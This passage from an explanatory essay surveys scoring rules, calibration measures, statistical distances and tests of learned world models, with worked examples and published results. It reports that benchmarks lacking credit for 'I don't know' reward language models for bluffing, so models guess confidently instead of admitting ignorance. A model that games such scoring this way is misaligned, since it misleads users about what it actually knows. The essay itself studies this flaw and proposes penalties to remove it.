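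Mărginean defends a unified approach by changing three parts of Oddie's set-up. Assessors choose the weights only once they know the truth, answers closer to the truth need not weigh more, and only mutually exclusive answers enter the sum. "Hot" therefore doesn't count alongside "hot and dry". If the truth is hot and rainy, Mărginean gives weight to errors about that state and about "cold and dry", but none to errors about the two states in between, "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". This produces nearly all the rankings Mărginean wants, except that certainty of "hot and dry" ties with an even split between the two in-between states, when the certainty should count as less inaccurate.

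The changes block Oddie's proof, but the resulting score is improper. Suppose the two weights are equal and someone gives a credence of 1/3 to each of "hot and rainy", "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". The expected penalty is 0.26. Moving to 1/2 on "hot and rainy" and 1/4 on each of the other two lowers it to 0.25, with no new evidence. Mărginean's approach therefore works for assessment after the fact, as Douven's does, but it doesn't provide a proper score that also rewards nearness to the truth.

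### Learning that a theory is false

Another objection is that scores can penalize scientific progress. Suppose your credences in three theories are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the first theory is true. An experiment rules out the third but provides no evidence about the other two, so your credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. This looks like an improvement, but your Brier score worsens from 1.102 to 1.125.

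The logarithmic score avoids this result if we apply it only to the theories themselves, because ruling out a falsehood always raises the credence in the truth. Dunn shows that the score can still improve when most of the credence moves to a theory further from the truth. In terms of the weather, suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Someone gives 0.8 to "cold, rainy, windy", which has one error, 0.19 to "hot, dry, still", which has two, and very little to the truth. When they learn that it is hot, their credence in "hot, dry, still" rises to 0.95. The logarithmic score improves because the credence in the truth rises from 0.003 to about 0.016, but the credences in rain and wind fall from about 0.8 to 0.03.

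Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress*, argue that real science often contains cases that the Brier score gets wrong. In the 19th century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. He was right that hands carried the disease but wrongly blamed particles from corpses instead of microbes. Lewis and colleagues imagine a typical doctor with a credence of 0.2 in transmission by hand and 0.01 in microbes. If the doctor accepts Semmelweis's evidence, the Brier score over all combinations of the two claims rises from 6.65 to 7.84, which counts as a loss of accuracy.

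Dunn's remedy is to give most of the weight to the basic claims. If only the two claims and their denials count, the doctor's score falls from 3.24 to 1.96, as it should. (Lewis and colleagues print 3.266 for the first figure, but their table gives 3.24.)

The remedy does not help with Lewis and colleagues' second case. In 1850, Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and water, and physicists took the result to refute Newton's particle theory in favour of Huygens's wave theory. Light comes in discrete units and obeys a wave equation, so each theory got one of these claims right. Lewis and colleagues imagine a physicist with a credence of 0.4 in each theory, 0.004 that both claims are true and 0.196 that neither is. After the experiment, Dunn's weighted score rises from 1.42 to 2.19.

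They conclude that either the Brier score does not measure accuracy, or accuracy is not the only thing that makes beliefs better. Dunn would answer that the physicist has overcommitted to the wave theory. However, the case doesn't depend on any preference for an even spread. The physicist's credence that neither claim is true has risen from 0.196 to 0.327, which raises the average number of errors from 1.19 to 1.32. The physicist is further from the truth, like the person who thinks there are 7 or 100 planets and learns that there are more than 7. If the experiment was still progress, as seems right, its value lay partly in what it made possible later, which we should not expect a score for credences at one moment to measure.

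### Choosing a score

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* disputes the usual case for the ranked probability score, which is that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. It argues that sensitivity to distance adds nothing to the usual aims of scoring. This is plausible if the aim is to find out which forecaster assigns the best probabilities to results, but less so if near misses are useful, as they are when someone predicts how many chairs a party will need. Even then, the right distance depends on the purpose. Schoenfield notes that if a host is planning a game for pairs, 13 guests is closer to 15 than 14 is.

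Oddie's theorem stands, so any score of the kind it covers must lack either propriety or weak proximity. For training a model or asking people for their credences, it is better to give up weak proximity, because an improper score distorts the credences it is supposed to assess. The replies show that a proper score can still reward nearness to a considerable extent. But its total is not a pure measure of closeness to the truth, since putting half one's credence on one and half on five can score the same as being certain of four. For numerical forecasts, the formula for the continuous ranked probability score suggests a practical solution. Developers can train on the full score and report the average distance from the truth separately, as long as nobody uses that average to adjust the forecasts.

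## Calibration and statistical distance in machine learning

We can't tell from one rainy day whether a forecaster was right to give a 90% chance of rain, but we can learn more from a large group of forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 90% of the days when they give a 90% chance of rain, on 20% of the days when they give 20%, and so on for every probability they state.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, as the most common measure of how far a model falls short. It groups the forecasts by stated probability and averages the gaps between statement and frequency:

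$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - o_k|$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $n_k$ the number in group $k$, $f_k$ the probability stated in that group and $o_k$ the share of its days on which it rained. Take a forecaster who makes ten forecasts:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The error is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1. Some of this error is unavoidable with so few days, since it cannot rain on exactly nine tenths of five days.

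It rained on four of the ten days. A rival forecaster who knows only this frequency and says 0.4 every day has a calibration error of zero, but the forecasts are useless for deciding on which days to take an umbrella.

### What calibration leaves out

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show what the rival lacks. The version below counts only the squared error of the rain forecast, so it is half the Brier score defined earlier. Here $p_t$ is the forecast on day $t$, $y_t$ is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and $\bar o$ is the overall frequency of rain.

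$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (p_t - y_t)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a calibration error with squared gaps, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the frequency of rain differs more between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

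| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The miscalibrated forecaster does far better because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0 is an easy fix that would lower the score to 0.08. Such replacements can't improve the rival's forecasts, because they are the same every day.

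Not every measure of error splits like this. With absolute errors, the distance from the forecasts to their repaired versions is 0.10 and the distance from those to the outcomes is 0.16. These add up to 0.26, but the total error is 0.18. Pettigrew's blog post *How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?* reports a theorem that if accuracy is always the sum of the two parts, the distance must be a Bregman divergence. This family includes squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and every member that the theorem covers gives a strictly proper score. Anyone who wants to separate calibration from the rest of accuracy in this way therefore needs a proper score.

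### Distance from calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) also has the technical fault that a tiny change in a model's predictions can change it by almost 0.5. Suppose half of all days are dry and half are rainy, and a forecaster gives a 0.49 chance of rain before every dry day and a 0.51 chance before every rainy one. The ECE is 0.49, but it would be 0 if the forecaster said 0.5 every day. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses an example of this kind to demonstrate the problem.

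The problem arises in practice because neural networks rarely output exactly the same probability twice. Engineers therefore sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5. In the two-forecast example, an odd number of equal-width bins puts both forecasts in the middle bin and gives an error of 0, while an even number separates them and gives 0.49.

Błasiok and colleagues propose to measure instead how far a model $f$ is from the nearest perfectly calibrated model $g$:

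$$\text{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbf{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

The forecaster who says 0.49 or 0.51 is at most 0.01 from calibration, since moving each forecast by 0.01 gives a forecast of 0.5 every day.

This distance can depend on facts that can't be inferred from the forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4 on 15 days, of which 9 are rainy, and 0.6 on another 15, of which 6 are rainy. If nobody can tell the days within each group apart, the nearest calibrated forecast is 0.5 every day, at a distance of 0.1. But suppose each day has its own recognisable conditions, which determine whether it rains. Then a calibrated forecaster could say 0.5 on five of the rainy days in the first group and five of the dry days in the second, and keep the other 20 forecasts the same. It would rain on exactly 40%, 50% and 60% of the days with forecasts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the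 average change would be only about 0.03.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can avoid this ambiguity. Such a measure can at best determine the distance up to a square, so it may not distinguish a small distance from roughly its square. They identify several measures that achieve this accuracy. They also correct the binned error by adding the width of the widest bin, which gives an upper limit on the true distance.

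*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general, even when the conditions are also known, although efficient approximations exist. The number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

### Closeness relative to a set of tests

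Distance from calibration is still not distance from the true probabilities, since the forecaster who always says 0.4 is at distance zero. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, get nearer to that by asking whether anyone could tell a model's predictions from reality. Their method treats the model as a generator of made-up outcomes. For each case $i$, such as a patient, it draws an outcome $\tilde o_i$ with the probability that the model states. A test $A$ looks at a case and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* from reality, for a given class of tests and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every test in the class satisfies

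$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i) = 1]\bigr| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $o^*_i$ is the real outcome. In the ten-day example, suppose that the barometer fell before the five days with a forecast of 0.9 and before no others. The table shows how often each of two tests answers 1.

| Test | Real outcomes | Outcomes drawn from 0.9 or 0.1 | Outcomes drawn from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
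| The barometer fell and it rained | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A forecaster that always predicts 0.4 is a perfect model if only the test for rain counts. If both tests count, its largest gap is 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the other forecaster. Which model is closer to reality therefore depends on the class of tests.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival. The board may see only patients and outcomes, or it may also see the program's prediction for each patient. It may also be able to query the program about other patients, or read its code. If the board sees the predictions, whether the program passes the board's tests is closely related to *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups of patients as well as overall.

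To build a model that passes, a program searches for a test that the current model fails, corrects the model in the direction the test reveals, and repeats. Each correction brings the model nearer to the true probabilities, so the process must end. If the board cannot query the model, the model needs to be only moderately more complex than the tests, however complex reality is. When the board can query it, the tests can use the model's answers as shortcuts in hard calculations. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that the model may then need to be far more complex than the tests.

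A model can pass every feasible test and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation can separate the two groups. A model that predicts a 0.5 probability of survival for everyone passes all feasible tests, although it is off by 0.5 for each patient. For a doctor limited to the same calculations, this model is as good as any that the doctor could check. A new blood test that separated the two groups would reveal these errors.

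### Three distances between distributions

If the class contains every possible yes-or-no test, the largest gap between a model and reality is the *total variation distance*. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The *Wasserstein distance* also takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Picture each distribution as piles of earth, one on each outcome. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves:

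$$W(P,Q) = \min \mathbf{E}\,|X - Y|$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing a draw $X$ from $P$ with a draw $Y$ from $Q$. This distance also corresponds to the class of tests whose numerical result changes by at most 1 when the outcome changes by one unit.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined earlier, does not come from a class of tests in this way. It is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the outcomes favour the true distribution over the model. Suppose that each spring a river rises by 0, 1 or 10 metres, with the probabilities in the first row:

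| | 0 m | 1 m | 10 m | KL divergence from truth | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 m |
| Model B | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.90 m |

Model A often predicts a one-metre rise when the river will not rise at all. Model B misplaces less probability, but it predicts no rise in most springs when the river will rise ten metres. B is closer to the truth under KL divergence and total variation, but A is closer under Wasserstein distance.

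KL divergence and total variation distance can also rank models differently. If model B gave the flood a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, its total variation distance would barely change, from 0.09 to 0.10, but its KL divergence would rise to 0.37 and rank it below A. Total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but the reverse is not true.

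Of the three, only Wasserstein distance rewards near misses, so only it is open to Miller's objection about the choice of vocabulary.

### When no available model is true

A learner that considers only two models, both wrong, can't find the truth, but enough data will still make it almost certain of one of them. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian learner's credence concentrates on the models it considers that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In 1982 Halbert White showed the corresponding result for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the model that gives the data the highest probability.

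Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. The log odds therefore change, on average, by the difference between the models' divergences from the truth. In the river example, they move towards B by an average of 0.234 − 0.148, or about 0.087, each spring. By chance, A may remain more probable for the first century, but eventually the learner becomes almost certain of B.

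KL divergence ignores how much harm an error does, so the model nearest the truth by this measure can be the worst one to act on. Suppose a ten-metre flood comes once in ten springs. Model A has this frequency exactly right, while model B puts it at once in a hundred. The learner still discards A, because A is wrong about whether the river will rise by one metre or not at all, which may not matter to anyone. More data only makes the learner more confident in B's wrong flood frequency.

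If two options are equally near the truth, credence may not settle. A learner who tosses a fair coin and considers only biases of 1/4 and 3/4 will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a limitation of this kind in trigram models, an early type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. A trigram model must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the two openings are equally common, the trigram model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence gives "her mind" and "his mind" a probability of one half each. It is wrong half the time, and no trigram model can do better.

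### How well calibrated language models are

Current models can easily represent that sentence, so the remaining question is how well they judge what they know. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model answered every question three times, each time giving a probability that its answer was right. Some questions needed spatial reasoning, some needed exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

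The Brier score here is the squared error of the stated probability that the chosen answer is right. The last column, added to their results, gives the score each participant would have received by stating their overall accuracy every time. This score is the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score for a constant, calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
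| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often, while Opus was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but better than both at making this distinction. Flash-Lite would have had a much better Brier score if it had given a probability of 55% every time.

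ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and saying 25%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models. Someone who is right a quarter of the time has less uncertainty to deal with than someone who is right two thirds of the time, and Opus 4.1 fails the comparison even though its stated confidence is informative.

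The ECE was computed with ten bins of width 0.1. After Błasiok and colleagues' correction, Opus 4.6's ECE guarantees only that the model is within about 0.17 of a calibrated one, even ignoring sampling error. The questions are few and deliberately awkward, and the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. On the unanswerable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident on questions where people might expect overconfidence.

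All 15 models had been through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, so the study can't show how that stage affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers are well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites a study of models trained on human feedback in which the confidence they stated in words was more reliable than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, so stated confidence can still be usable when post-training has made those probabilities less reliable.

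### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, favours calibration. They consider all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and define the calibration error $\delta$ as the difference between how often the model produces one of these statements and how often one appears in the training text. This is a single test of the kind that Dwork and colleagues use. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would improve the model's average logarithmic score. Training optimises that score, so it should remove most of the error in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

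Calibration of this kind does not prevent false statements. Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday, but texts that mention birthdays always give a date. A calibrated model has no reason to prefer any date, so it spreads its probability over the year. When it generates a sentence, it picks one date and asserts it, and it is nearly always wrong. The general result is

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

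Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false. The classification error $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements misclassified when we use the model's probabilities to sort an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make. The bound implies that, for facts without any pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should be wrong about at least about 20% of birthdays.

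A program that answers a few memorised questions and outputs "I don't know" for all others makes no errors, but it matches the training text poorly. Matching the distribution of text is a different goal from getting close to the truth, even if every sentence in the text is true.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (they print 2, but the formula gives 3). The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at a confidence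 of 0.8, and −0.2 points at a confidence of 0.7.

This removes the reward for bluffing, but it reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. *ConfidenceBench* requires models to state the probability itself, and the better models' answers suggest that they can often identify their own guesses.

### Can a learner certify that it is close?

A forecaster's own confidence cannot establish that its probabilities are right. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster with coherent beliefs is certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Kim (2024) points out in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* that this certainty does not guarantee calibration.

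Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, ask when a machine could prove that it is close to the truth. The proof may use mathematics and the recorded data, but no general assumption about how the data arise, such as that observations are independent and identically distributed. They define a machine as having learned a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and the machine can prove this. They prove that if no machine could learn a target in this sense, even with unlimited time, memory and data, then there is some distance from that target such that no finite learning rule can have a proof that it is closer than that.

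Suppose there were proofs for arbitrarily small distances. An unlimited machine could then search through all possible proofs until it found one for a given precision, and run the rule that the proof certifies. By repeating this for ever smaller distances, it would learn the target, which contradicts the assumption that no machine can.

The theorem is therefore conditional, and it does not imply that every learned model lacks a certificate. It also does not imply that the models it covers are inaccurate, since a model could be within 0.001 of the truth in every case without anyone being able to prove it from the record.

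It also leaves ordinary statistical guarantees in place for anyone who accepts their assumptions. If each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, the share of rainy days over 1,000 days has a more than 98% chance of being within 0.05 of the true probability. Kim and Kang call such reasoning circular when the target is the true probability, because it assumes that this probability is the same every day. "Circular" seems too strong, since one can assume that a probability is constant without assuming its value. The real weakness is that no finite record can prove the assumption, which is a version of the problem of induction.

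Their own example of a learnable target is the probability of a sentence in a finite collection of everything people have said or written. A machine with the whole collection can find this probability by counting, so the example avoids the problem only because nothing is left to predict. They acknowledge that it does not cover new sentences, which language models deal with all the time. A guarantee about new sentences, or about tomorrow's weather, needs an assumption that goes beyond the data, though the data can still give reasons to reject that assumption. For example, if it rained on 20% of the first 500 days and 60% of the next 500, the forecaster should stop assuming that the probability of rain is constant.

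## Tests of whether a learned model has the right structure

Calibration and divergences compare a model's predictions with outcomes. A model can do well on both and still have the wrong structure, as a lookup table of tic-tac-toe positions would. The error may appear only when someone uses the model for a new purpose or in unfamiliar circumstances.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model must have the right structure if it always allows exactly the legal next moves. They also show that a model can be right about the next move nearly all the time and have no structure at all. In their example, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal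 move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

### Same state, different state

Their tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Take a corridor with five positions, numbered from the left. A walker starts at position 1 and steps left (L) or right (R), but cannot go past either end. The paths R and RRL both lead to position 2, so the same further steps are possible after either. The path RR leads to position 3. Telling positions 2 and 3 apart requires looking two steps ahead, because L and R are possible from both, but LL is possible from position 3 and not from position 2.

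The *sequence compression* test takes two paths to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if the two sets of continuations are identical and 0 otherwise.

The *sequence distinction* test takes two paths to different states and finds the shortest continuations that separate them, meaning those that are possible after the first path but not the second, such as LL. *Recall* is the share of these that the model also allows only after the first path. *Precision* is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct. The random disc-dropper scores 1 on compression because it treats all positions alike, but its recall is 0.

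Both tests evaluate a world model's predictions about actions. They first convert its probabilities into yes-or-no answers, since a language model gives every continuation a nonzero probability. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if every step has a probability above 0.01.

### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data contained only origins, destinations and lists of directions such as "north". They trained one model on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, another on the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

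For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The last three columns give the share of routes that stayed valid when each turn had a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of a detour.

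| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The shortest training routes average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of such routes will have no detours. This is close to the 69% of the model's routes that stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

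Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The reconstructed map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. A few slips could not explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

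The model that produced the impossible map also handled detours well, so an incoherent map does not always make a model fragile. In this experiment, fragility matched the distinction scores more closely than the compression score, but three models are too few to show that this holds in general.

The compression score is also very strict. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the pair scores 0. A model trained on shortest routes should also give a low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the test can wrongly count this as evidence that the model hasn't learned the street. The detour results avoid both problems because they come from checking the routes directly.

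Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. A model trained on championship games of Othello did badly on both tests and failed after detours, while one trained on synthetic games did well. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated, but its compression score was 0.21 and its recall was 0.56.

### Testing a model by what it learns next

The way a model learns a new task may reveal its structure even when its existing predictions don't. Someone who knows where the walker is in the corridor needs only a few examples to learn a rule such as "the light is on at positions 2 and 5". In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a test they call an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from limited data in some ways rather than others.

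The tester must first postulate a world model, which here means a set of states $\Phi$ and a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state. In the corridor, $\phi(\text{R}) = \phi(\text{RRL}) = 2$. This definition covers only the current state and not the effects of actions. For worlds with finitely many states, the procedure is:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the model further on 100 examples with these labels.
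3. Record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Start again from the original model with new labels, for 100 sets of labels in all.

If position 2 has the label 1, a model with the right structure should predict 1 for every path to position 2, including paths that were not among the examples. Let $m_D(x)$ be the model's prediction after training on the examples $D$. The two scores are

$$R = \Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')], \qquad D_{\text{s}} = \Pr[m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')]$$

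$R$ measures whether the model treats inputs that share a state alike, and $D_{\text{s}}$ measures whether it distinguishes different states. Two different states share a label half the time by chance, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so they don't change if the states are renamed or described in different coordinates.

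All five kinds of network tested nearly always predicted legal moves. In the five-position corridor, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

The networks seem partly to have learned which moves are legal rather than the full state. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves and 0.46 for boards that allowed the same ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because predicting the next move doesn't directly reward learning more than which moves are legal.

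It is less clear that the scores predict how useful a model will be. Vafa and colleagues trained ten networks, half of which had no earlier training on Othello games, on three new tasks, such as telling which player has more discs. In their printed results, networks with a higher ratio $R/(1-D_{\text{s}})$ tended to be less accurate on each task. They conclude instead that networks with better scores learn new tasks better, and report correlations between the ratio and accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the printed scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. For example, the transformer with earlier training was 95.6% accurate at telling who had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the one without. Yet the one without scored slightly higher for respecting states (0.71) and much higher for distinguishing them (0.84).

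The probe comes closest to grading a world model, but it measures what the model learns next rather than the predictions it already makes, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four rows of the table of things a measure can grade.

### Orbits and forces

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that can predict planets' orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions without this law, because he had found in the 17th century that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law later explained the ellipses and also applies to other problems.

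They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. They then trained it further on 100 small tasks, each a simple function of the planet's state, meaning its mass, relative position and relative velocity. For comparison they used an *oracle*, a learner that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones. (Unlike the version for finitely many states, this one depends on coordinates, because a linear function of $x$ and $y$ is not generally linear in distance and angle.)

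Next they trained the transformer to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They ran this search for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies.

| Source of the predicted forces | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, and the oracle in all five samples | $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Transformer, galaxy 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
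| Transformer, galaxy 4 | $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Transformer, galaxy 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. Three of the transformer's five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the results, which show that the model gets the forces wrong but not that it contains five laws. All five samples came from the predictions of one trained model, and a search for a formula to fit inaccurate predictions could return a different one each time by chance.

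Part of the task may also be impossible, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and so cannot be worked out from its positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two of the true forces for each test orbit, which left only the change in distance to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the program found $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong.

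*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear fit to its internal representations of the bins explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates.

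Liu and colleagues instead gave exact coordinates to new transformers and added noise during training to make the models less sensitive to their own errors. They then looked for the ellipse and the force in the transformers' internal activity.

| Positions the transformer can see | Variation in the ellipse explained | Variation in the force explained |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 99.8% | About 90% |
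| Last 2 | About 90% | 99.9% |

A transformer learns something like Kepler's model when given 100 positions of an orbiting body, and something like Newton's when given two. The Keplerian model predicts orbits more accurately, so choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would reject the Newtonian one.

However, the design of the experiment makes the Newtonian result less surprising. When only the last two positions are available, predicting the next one requires working out how much gravity bends the path. Every planet in these simulations also orbits a star of the same mass, which removes the variation in mass that caused problems before. Finding the force in the transformer's internal activity also doesn't establish that the transformer would use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, which would have tested this.

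### Searching for failures

Another test looks for cases that make the model fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model *sound* if it never makes an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 chess models and had each play against several opponents. The most effective opponent always chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

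None of the models was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the model's own preferred moves, corrected where necessary. This rose to 67% when the opponent played random moves and 97% against the adversary. The 97% figure is close to a worst-case measure, so it is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary play.

Balogh and Jelasity criticise the threshold in the taxi tests as ad hoc. Their own method needs no threshold and also works for worlds with infinitely many states. But soundness is only part of having the right structure, since a model that predicted just one legal move in every position would be sound. Like the taxi tests, their method evaluates predictions about actions, but it checks only the model's top-ranked move.

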